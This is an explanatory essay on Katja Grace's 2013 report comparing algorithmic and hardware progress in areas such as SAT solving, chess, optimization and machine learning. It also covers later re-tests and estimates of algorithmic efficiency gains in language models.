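# Katja Grace's Finding That Algorithmic Progress Rivals Hardware Progress

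## What the 2013 report measured and what it found

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) surveys how quickly computer algorithms improve. Grace wrote it as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the long-run consequences of artificial intelligence. She gathered records from six areas of computing, including chess programs and fusion simulations, and examined how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from faster computers. She found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware.

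An algorithm is a procedure for solving a problem, and most problems can be solved by more than one algorithm. On the same machine, sorting a million names takes something like a trillion steps with a naive method and about twenty million with a good one. Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same amount of computation, or the same performance from less. Hardware progress means building better machines, which do more computation per second or per dollar. Renting a thousand extra machines also provides more computation, but it is not hardware progress, and the difference matters for at least one of Grace's six areas.

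### Why MIRI wanted the data

MIRI (2013) released the report on 2 August and explained in its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, that it had collected the data to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics". The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. The process would stall if these returns were poor and keep accelerating if they were good enough. Nobody had such a machine to observe, so Yudkowsky wanted the rival views stated precisely enough for historical data to count against them.

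Grace studied the record of existing algorithms because she reasoned that a mind made of software can improve as quickly as its algorithms can. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve and whether they improve smoothly or in jumps, since whoever makes a jump may get far ahead. She did not expect future progress simply to match historical rates, because machine researchers might be more productive than human ones and investment would probably be much larger.

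### Subtracting the hardware

Most records of computing performance mix hardware and algorithmic progress, because each year's programs run on that year's machines. Grace separated the two mainly by subtraction. For a given period, she estimated how many times computing speed had doubled and how much each doubling improved performance, measured in whatever unit the field uses. She multiplied these two estimates, subtracted the result from the total improvement, and credited the remainder to algorithms.

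Grace attributed the remainder to algorithms, so if her estimate of hardware's contribution was ten points too low, her estimate for algorithms was ten points too high. The remainder can also include the effect of anything other than faster chips that raises performance, such as a larger budget. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, noted that most of Grace's estimates required substantial judgment. She could largely avoid the problem in two areas, because testers had run old and new programs on the same or similar machines.

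Grace's figure of 50 to 100 percent compares the gains from algorithms with the gains from hardware, not with total progress. If algorithms improved half as much as hardware, they accounted for a third of all progress, and if they improved as much as hardware, they accounted for half.

Shares like these also make sense only on a logarithmic scale, because speedups multiply. Suppose machines become about 1,000 times faster and better algorithms give a further factor of 32, for a combined speedup of about 32,000. Hardware then accounts for about ten doublings and algorithms for five, so algorithms contributed about 50 percent as much as hardware, even though 32 is only about 3 percent of 1,000.

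What Grace could measure differed a good deal from one area to the next:

| Area | Measured rate | Source of the data | Estimate of hardware's share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Solving time down 19% a year on repeated problems (5–15% in the summary) | Solver competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 | No; machines nearly constant, so the rate is mostly algorithmic |
| Game playing | Chess up about 50 Elo points a year, Go about one stone a year | Rating lists, game servers, matches against people | Yes: about half, with very noisy estimates for chess |
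| Factoring | Record number grows by 5.5 digits a year | Lists of factoring records | No: "unclear" |
| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed; no single rate | A US government-sponsored case for more simulation | Yes: about half |
| Operations research | Mixed integer programming solvers double in speed each year | Mostly tests by people who make solvers | No overall share; the main tests held machines constant |
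| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Public evaluations and researchers' impressions | No |

The report estimates hardware's share of progress only for games and physics simulation, and the headline finding is based mainly on these two areas. In both, the estimate is about half, which means algorithms contributed about as much as hardware. That matches the top of the headline range. Grace shows no calculation for the bottom of the range, 50 percent, which is probably an allowance for noise. In her conclusion, she also listed the rates of progress for SAT and mixed integer programming as suggesting rough equality, but she did not convert either into a unit that could be compared with hardware progress.

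### Old and new solvers on similar machines

In a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, a program called a solver has to determine whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Programmers enter their solvers in a regular competition, and the organizers publish every solver's time on every problem. Grace used data from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests, which included 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. The organizers change most of the problems between contests, but 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that at least one solver could solve appeared in two consecutive contests.

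For each of the 189 problems, Grace divided the best time in the later contest by the best time in the earlier one. The ratios averaged 0.65, meaning that problems took 35 percent less time after two years, or about 19 percent less per year. Most ratios were spread almost evenly between zero and one, but about six percent of the problems hardly changed, and a few took two to ten times longer than before. Harder problems improved more. Those that had initially taken under a second got 9 percent faster to solve each year, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds got 24 percent faster. Grace pointed out that this pattern suggests progress on a given problem slows as the problem becomes easy.

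The pace was also uneven, at 13 percent a year between the first two contests and 36 percent between the last two. For 2011 the organizers switched to newer processors with a slightly lower clock speed, four times the cache and sixteen times the memory. Grace judged the difference in pace too large for the new machines to explain, though some of that 36 percent may well have come from the hardware. Her averaging method, on the other hand, understates progress because it gives too much weight to problems that some solver happened to finish unusually quickly in the first year.

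The figure in Grace's own summary, 5 to 15 percent a year, is harder to account for. Her tables give 19 percent for the industrial and handcrafted problems. For randomly generated problems, they give 12 percent at the quick end of each problem type and 29 percent at the slow end. Only the 12 percent falls within the summary's range. The tables are the better guide because they show where their numbers come from.

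Mixed integer programming, the other area where the hardware stayed nearly constant, belongs to operations research, the mathematics of planning. The task is to find the cheapest or most profitable plan under a set of linear constraints when some of the quantities, such as the number of planes an airline buys, must be whole numbers. Grace drew on tests of CPLEX, a commercial solver, by Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), Bixby reported that, on 1,852 real-world problems, the 2007 version of CPLEX was 29,530 times as fast as the 1991 version, close to a doubling every year. Hernandez and Brown, who extended the series to 21 years, put the doubling time at 13 months.

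They also pointed out that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains, since his company sold such solvers. But he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds and recorded that time for anything unsolved, which understates how long the old, slow versions needed, so the true speedup may be larger.

The most often quoted figure from this field is much larger. Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. He attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

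The 82-year figure is an extrapolation from a shorter test recorded in Bixby's slides. In November 2002 he ran the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same type of machine, which makes it about 43,500 times as fast. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives about 82 years. The 43 million figure is extrapolated in the same way from the measured 43,500-fold speedup from algorithms.

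The example is also a single problem, and Grace thought it very likely that Grötschel had chosen it to show a large speedup. It is a linear program, which is simpler than a mixed integer program because no variables have to be whole numbers. The gap between algorithms and hardware is smaller when counted in doublings, with about fifteen from algorithms and ten from processors, a ratio of 1.5. For another class of linear programs, Grace cited factors of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from hardware, which is close to parity in doublings, with little further algorithmic progress between 2004 and 2011.

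How do these rates compare with hardware? Grace did not convert them, and the arithmetic that follows is not hers. If a problem takes 19 percent less time each year, solvers become 1/0.81, or 1.23, times as fast each year. Their speed then doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1/0.81) ≈ 3.3 years.

If hardware doubles every two years, SAT solvers improved at about 0.6 of hardware's rate (2/3.3), based on a 19 percent yearly cut. The round figure of 10 percent in Grace's conclusion means a doubling every 6.6 years and a ratio of about 0.3. Mixed integer programming doubled yearly, which gives a ratio of 2. These two areas have the cleanest measurements. Mixed integer programming is above the headline range of 0.5 to 1, while SAT is just inside it with the 19 percent figure and below it with the 10 percent figure. If hardware doubles every 18 months instead, the three ratios drop to about 0.46, 0.23 and 1.5.

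### Factoring and physics

To factor a number is to find the primes that multiply to give it. This is very slow for large numbers, and some widely used encryption depends on its being slow. The largest number that anyone had factored grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. (Grace's summary assigns this rate to the last two decades, but 202 extra digits at 5.5 a year take about 37 years, which fits the longer period in the body of her report.)

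The processor time behind each factoring record rose about ten-thousand-fold from 1990. Grace counted that time in units that roughly adjust for processor speed, so the increase includes more processors and longer runs as well as better chips. Much of it may be extra spending rather than hardware progress. Separating hardware's contribution from that of algorithms would require knowing how much more work each extra digit should take, and Grace found no satisfactory measure of this. She left hardware's share "unclear", and the factoring results neither support nor weaken the report's main finding.

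Physics simulation supports the headline finding, but the evidence is weak. Grace relied on a chart of magnetic fusion simulations in which better algorithms and better hardware contributed roughly equal gains in "effective speed." The chart came with little explanation, and its source, *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003), used the fusion data to argue for 100 to 1,000 times more computing power and about $20 million a year for a team to write the software. Scientists who want money for both computers and algorithms have good reason to show a field in which both have produced gains. Grace warned that the examples were probably selected to show progress.

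Grace took a second example from the same project, simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers brought three orders of magnitude of improvement, and better theory and algorithms brought another seven. Grace treated this much larger gain from algorithms as an anecdote, and it does not seem to have changed her main conclusion.

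### Grace's own warnings

Grace described the report as a collection of first glances and stated most of its weaknesses herself. She had looked where improvement was easy to measure, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* guessed that she had chosen the areas largely by which data were easiest to get. That is a reasonable way to begin a survey, but it probably pushes the estimates up. People hear about the algorithms that improve quickly, and researchers in a field with a clear score work on raising it, perhaps while neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Grace advised readers to treat many of her estimates as "optimistic rather than representative". *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes a later count, in which 30 to 43 percent of algorithms improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems.

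Grace trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys because competition organizers choose their problems before anyone knows the results. SAT solving shows how much the two can differ. The researcher João Marques-Silva had compiled a history of solving times to illustrate how fast the field had moved. The time for one of his problems fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001, a factor of about 180,000. If it had fallen 19 percent a year, as times did in the competitions, the factor would have been about 4.4. The periods differ, and it is unclear what hardware Marques-Silva's times came from, so his choice of problems may not explain the whole gap.

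*Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a summary of the evidence by the research group AI Impacts, repeats the 50 to 100 percent figure "with low confidence", which seems about right.

Grace measured outputs but had little data on how many people had worked on each problem, or for how long, which may be the most serious limitation for MIRI's purposes. She assumed that effort stayed roughly stable over short periods. Return on investment cannot be calculated without knowing the investment, and gains can appear long after much of the work behind them. In Bixby's chart of mixed integer programming gains from one CPLEX version to the next, a label for 1998 reads "Mined Theoretical Backlog". Mathematicians had been publishing work since the 1950s on cutting planes, a way of tightening the constraints so that the search ends sooner. The 1998 speedup drew on some four decades of this research,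 which commercial solvers had made little use of until then.

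## Separating algorithms from hardware: old programs on new computers

Chess gave Grace her longest record of progress, but she had trouble separating the contributions of algorithms and hardware. Chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent. Grace found that the best programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. To subtract hardware's share, she needed to know how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast, but her sources disagreed.

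The oldest evidence came from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson played versions of the program BELLE against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level of moves BELLE looked ahead added about 200 points to its rating. A program needs roughly six times the speed to look one level deeper, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points. The gain was smaller above 2,000 points, a rating the best programs reached around 1980. Newer evidence came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. In 2008 the association switched to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace estimated that each doubling in the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that the operating system added about 30. That left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling in speed, compared with the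 usual figure of 60 on chess forums.

If speed doubles every two years, then at 60 points per doubling, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points a year and algorithms supply the other 20, or two-thirds as much. At 30 points per doubling, hardware supplies 15 points and algorithms supply 35, more than twice as much. With the BELLE figure, hardware supplies almost 39 points and algorithms 11. The ratio of algorithms' contribution to hardware's could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3. Grace's estimate that hardware accounts for about half of progress is a reasonable middle value, but the chess data do not establish it.

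Rating lists can combine the effects of better programs and better hardware. At the end of 2008, the top rating on the Swedish list jumped by what AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts as four years of normal progress. The list began using a new computer at the same time as a new leading program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared. Grace also found jumps on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so she concluded that both the program and the computer had produced large gains.

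A longer record does not solve the problem. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates each tenfold increase in computing power with 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. At that rate, the 38 percent annual growth in computing power would explain about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year. But programs and computers improved together, so some of the gains associated with computing power may have come from better programs. Grace had made much the same objection to an older historical estimate, which implied that chess software had not improved between 1978 and 1989.

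In Go, Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, so each year's best program could give the previous year's an extra stone at the start and still play an even game. Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points at middle levels of play and less at higher levels, which she again judged consistent with hardware supplying about half of the improvement. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that chose its moves with neural networks, broke that trend. The best programs played like strong amateurs in 2013, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one without a handicap.

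### Slowing down a modern chess program

Grace suggested a more reliable method for future work: obtaining historical programs and running them on modern machines. The first notable attempt, Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), instead simulated running a modern program on older computers. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and limited the number of positions it could examine. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a PC processor introduced in 1994, it still played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1997. IBM beat Kasparov that year using a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

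Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, moved the date of the hardware on which Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov from 1994 to 1997 by timing Stockfish itself on old machines instead of relying on a general index of processor speed. Programs running on the home computers of their own day reached that level only around 2006. Since Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, ten years of better programming made up for about nine years of older hardware. The two contributions were close to equal, though Hippke warned that matching speeds to years can be off by a factor of a few. The timings also support the assumption that hardware speed doubles every two years, since Stockfish 8 examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 1989 processor and about 71,000 times as many on a 2021 one.

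Hippke's results also show why a fixed number of points per doubling cannot be right. At about 17 million positions per move, halving the computation lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 Elo points, while going from about 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 335. These figures come from games between copies of the same program, which tend to exaggerate differences in rating, but the exaggeration would have to be enormous to explain that contrast. The gain from a doubling also depends on the program. It fell below 70 points by around 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only beyond about 4 million for Houdini 3, a rival from around 2013.

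The second set of tests was a response to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. Christiano pointed out that programmers write for the computers they have, so some of what looks like better software is software that suits bigger machines and would have been little use on the old ones. He proposed two matches to measure this. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computation the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old program needs to catch up. This measurement also includes gains from adapting to bigger computers.

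In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested Rebel 6.0, from a line of programs that had won a world championship in 1992, on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. Those results couldn't show how far behind it was, so Hippke instead compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with one from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while good home processors had become about eight times as fast. Algorithms therefore contributed five doublings and hardware about three.

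Hippke also calculated the split in Elo points. The older version gained 189 points from eight times the computation. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a rating list that includes many different programs, or 631 in Stockfish's own tests against itself. Algorithms therefore account for 50 to 70 percent of the gain. All of these games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the test covers only eight years of one program's history.

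Adamczewski (2022) reached a lower figure for a longer period of chess history. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), he compared chess programs at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. Algorithms therefore contributed about 50 percent as much as hardware, which is the bottom of Grace's range.

### Why the choice of machine changes the answer

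These estimates can differ even when every measurement is correct, because programs and machines interact. Here is an example with invented numbers. An old and a new program each play on an old and a new machine, with these ratings:

| (invented ratings) | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| New program | 2,200 | 2,800 |

The total gain is 800 points. The new program is 200 points better than the old one on the old machine, which leaves 600 points for hardware. It is 500 points better on the new machine, which leaves 300 for hardware. So algorithms contributed either a third as much as hardware or about 1.7 times as much. The two answers differ by 300 points because the new program gains 600 points from the new machine and the old program gains only 300. More careful measurement can't assign those extra 300 points to the program or the machine, because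 it takes both to produce them.

One solution is to average each upgrade's gain over the two possible orders of upgrading. Erdil and Besiroglu do this for image recognition with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the contributors. In the example, algorithms get 350 points, the average of 200 and 500, and hardware gets 450. This divides the credit fairly, but someone who wants to know how much the new program would improve results on the old machine still needs the 200-point figure.

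Real programs can interact with hardware even more strongly than this. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a slow processor, although programs of its type can beat conventional ones on modern hardware. A test on a 1990s machine would therefore count the switch to neural networks as a step backward. In Go, by contrast, a commenter on Christiano's post reported that the neural-network program KataGo reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while considering just one line of play per move, and that old programs cannot reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter credited most of the improvement to new hardware, which had made it practical to train the networks. Comparing only the computers used to play the game leaves out that contribution.

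### Time leaps for solvers

The cleanest design compares the new program on the old machine directly with the old program on the new machine. In the invented example, these score 2,200 and 2,300, and the 100-point difference equals the difference between the averaged contributions of 350 and 450. The two differences are always equal, however strong the interaction, because the scores in the table's other two cells cancel out.

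Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran such a test, which they called a "time leap", for SAT solvers in 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes how they restored decades-old hardware and software, then ran 2019 solvers on machines from around 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on machines from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally over two decades.

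That result is more favorable to algorithms than Grace's SAT data suggest, since her competition figures imply 0.3 to 0.6 of hardware's rate. The two comparisons cover different periods and use different measures. The time leap counts how many problems are solved, so unlike Grace's averages, it also reflects progress on problems that solvers previously could not finish.

Koch and colleagues (2022) ran optimization solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on old and new hardware. Algorithms had become about nine times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed integer programs, while computers had become about 20 times as fast. The speedup for mixed integer programs amounts to a doubling about every 3.4 years, much slower than the yearly doubling that Bixby had measured between 1991 and 2007. But it leaves out progress on problems that the old solvers couldn't finish within the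 time limit, because there is no final time to compare. In a recent benchmark, 62 percent of the problems had once taken more than 24 hours and now took 104 seconds on average.

Counted in doublings wherever the source gives speedups, the re-tests come out as follows:

| Comparison | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Algorithms relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 32× | 8× | 1.7 |
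| Chess, longer history at fixed clock speed | – | – | about 0.5 |
| SAT, about 2000–2019 | – | – | about 1 |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | 0.7 |
| Mixed integer programs, 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | 1.3 |

Three of the five ratios fall within Grace's range of 0.5 to 1, and the other two are above it. That is a good result for a survey put together from rating lists and lecture slides. However, it covers the areas she chose, which she had warned were probably the fast-moving ones.

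### A survey of 113 problem families

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, chose their problems in a way that depends much less on reports of rapid progress. They went through 57 textbooks and listed every family of algorithms that the textbook authors considered important enough to discuss. A family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They found 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each, and traced the improvements through more than 1,137 research papers.

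They did not run any programs, but calculated progress from each algorithm's asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the input size, n, in the worst case. Only a discovery that lowered this growth rate counted as an improvement. To turn growth rates into speedups, they had to pick a value for n, which greatly affects the result. Replacing naive sorting, which takes on the order of n² steps, with a method that takes on the order of n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand, and about 50,000 when n is a million.

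They then compared the average yearly improvement of 110 families with the yearly improvement of computer chips on a standard speed test:

| Size of input (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

Improvement in the median family outpaces improvement in hardware only when n reaches about a trillion. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement at any size. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, generally because a new algorithm's running time grew as a power of n, while the old one's grew exponentially. Building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, went from exponential time to n³ to n log n, all in 1971.

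So the rough parity Grace found between algorithmic and hardware progress is not typical of algorithms in general. Few algorithm families improved at close to the average rate, and for inputs of ordinary size, most improved more slowly than hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu read the same survey more favorably, noting that the families that improve at all typically match or outpace hardware on moderately sized problems. Both readings are correct, and predicting progress on a new problem would require knowing in advance whether its family is one that improves.

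The survey probably understates practical progress. A SAT solver can become many times faster on the problems engineers give it while its worst case does not improve, and Sherry and Thompson's measure would show no progress. Their measure also leaves out the small refinements behind much of the progress in chess, which may be why Grace saw fairly smooth curves while they saw long flat stretches and sudden leaps.

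Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms, so they may have missed progress in the approximate ones that programmers often use instead. For example, finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantee a route no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, checked how common such gains are across 118 important problems. Approximation had significantly improved the growth rate for only about a fifth of them. For inputs of a thousand, a million and a billion, they calculated that 85 to 90 percent of the problems had no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm, almost regardless of how much error they allowed. Most of the families that did not improve in the 2021 survey therefore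 cannot have been advancing through approximation instead. Li and colleagues also cite a simpler explanation from work by Liu and others, that about half of the problems already have exact algorithms with the best possible growth rate.

A better growth rate does not guarantee a faster program either, because it leaves out constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1,000n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps until n passes 1,000. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for 65 percent of their algorithm families and found that including them barely changed the measured improvement. The well-known exception is matrix multiplication, where the theoretically fastest methods have constants so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had implemented them.

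This matters for the algorithms that AI systems found in the autumn of 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes an OpenAI result that 3-SAT, a restricted satisfiability problem, does not need exponential time. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) covers a proof that the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, takes about n√(log n) operations instead of n log n. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so if the constants are equal, the new method is at most about 4.5 times faster. If its constant is five times as large, it is slower than the old method at that size.

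## Does the finding hold for machine learning?

The last of Grace's six areas was machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Grace found "steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy for speech recognition, parsing and translation, and faster recent gains in some vision tasks. She did not separate the gains due to algorithms from those due to hardware.

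Parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, shows the pattern well. Reported accuracy rose from between 60 and 77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but had reached only 93.2 percent by 2008. Grace quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis as saying that in such work a nearly trivial method usually does fairly well, moderate effort brings a notable improvement, and after that researchers work very hard for a point or two. In speech recognition, one extrapolation implied that perfect transcription of news broadcasts would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training recordings.

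One exception was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Geoffrey Hinton's team got an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else was at about 25 percent. Grace quoted an email from Yann LeCun, who had pioneered the type of neural network the team used. LeCun called the method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited the victory to a "ridiculously efficient implementation" on graphics chips, which let the team train a network in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying variations.

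It is hard to say how much of that was algorithmic progress. The method was old, which suggests that hardware was responsible. But rival teams could buy the same chips, and Hinton's team had written the code that made good use of them. In chess, programs and machines interact during play. Here the chips also sped up the experiments that produced the tricks, so subtraction can't separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms.

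### From accuracy to compute

Accuracy is a poor measure of long-run progress because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The parser that improved from 90 to 93.2 percent gained only 3.2 points, but it made about a third fewer mistakes. Suppose a program's error rate halves whenever its compute grows tenfold. Three tenfold increases would cut its error rate from 20 percent to 10, then 5, then 2.5, so its accuracy would rise by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. If better algorithms made the program ten times as efficient every few years, its accuracy gains would shrink in the same way, even though the algorithms were improving at a steady rate.

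Hernandez and Brown pointed out that accuracy records also don't account for compute, since a team can set one by using a better method or by using more compute. They instead measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. If an old method needs C floating-point operations (FLOP) to reach that accuracy and a new method needs C/f, then f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is the compute actually used multiplied by this gain. For example, a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

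Hernandez and Brown (2020) used public code to train AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and its successors. They counted the operations each network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. This makes 5.5 doublings from algorithms and 3.5 from hardware, a ratio of 1.6, which is above Grace's range of 0.5 to 1.

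The figure of 44 would have been 30 if AlexNet's training had been stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. A larger omission makes the figure too low. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought they had underestimated progress. They also found a faster rate in translation, with a 61-fold gain in three years.

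The estimated pace also depends on the target. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that it can vary about tenfold between easy and hard targets. Old methods might need almost any amount of compute to reach a hard target.

### A statistical estimate for language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not retrain old models. They fitted a formula to published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a known relationship between loss and size:

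L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of the model's parameters, or adjustable values, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6ND operations. The researchers represent algorithmic progress by letting each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, at a constant exponential rate. A 2020 model then behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more text.

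In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows about 2.7 times a year, which most later work rounds to 3. This compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the researchers warned that they had not observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula assumes all developers in a given year are equally good. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods feel less need for huge datasets, models trained on little text will do surprisingly well. The formula will then underestimate the value of extra text and attribute gains from bigger datasets to algorithmic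 progress. If the best developers also gather the most text, the bias is in the opposite direction.

Whitfill's evidence for the first possibility is the exponent β. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, give a β of about 0.37, but the formula's best fit was about 0.04. The rate of progress is a time coefficient divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that correction applied to the whole rate, compute requirements would halve about every 76 months, and algorithms would improve at a third of hardware's traditional pace.

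Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. But developers clearly aren't equally good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The ninefold correction is probably too large, though. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 survey for Epoch AI.

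### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid this bias because the experimenter chooses both the algorithm and the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, removed modern innovations one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations cut compute by less than a factor of two. Going from an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, to a modern model cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

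Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scale. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer, the design that replaced it, can relate any word directly to any earlier one. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They estimate the advantage at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute used in 2017.

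The other such improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at small scale but diverge as compute increases.

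Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. The Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6, a combined gain of roughly 3,360. The share of the two scale-dependent changes, on a logarithmic scale, is

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

Two changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

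The comparison with hardware therefore depends on the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from a decade of Moore's law. That is 4.3 doublings against 5, and the ratio of about 0.9 is within Grace's range. At the 2023 scale, the same innovations give almost 12 doublings, more than twice as many as hardware.

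The extra doublings may not be due to compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found better methods for small runs. Christiano had made a similar point about chess programmers.

The measured rate also depends on the old model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a larger "mixture-of-experts" model every year but invents nothing new. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text, and they assume it is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. The developer's compute-equivalent gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer,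 so the growth rate is zero.

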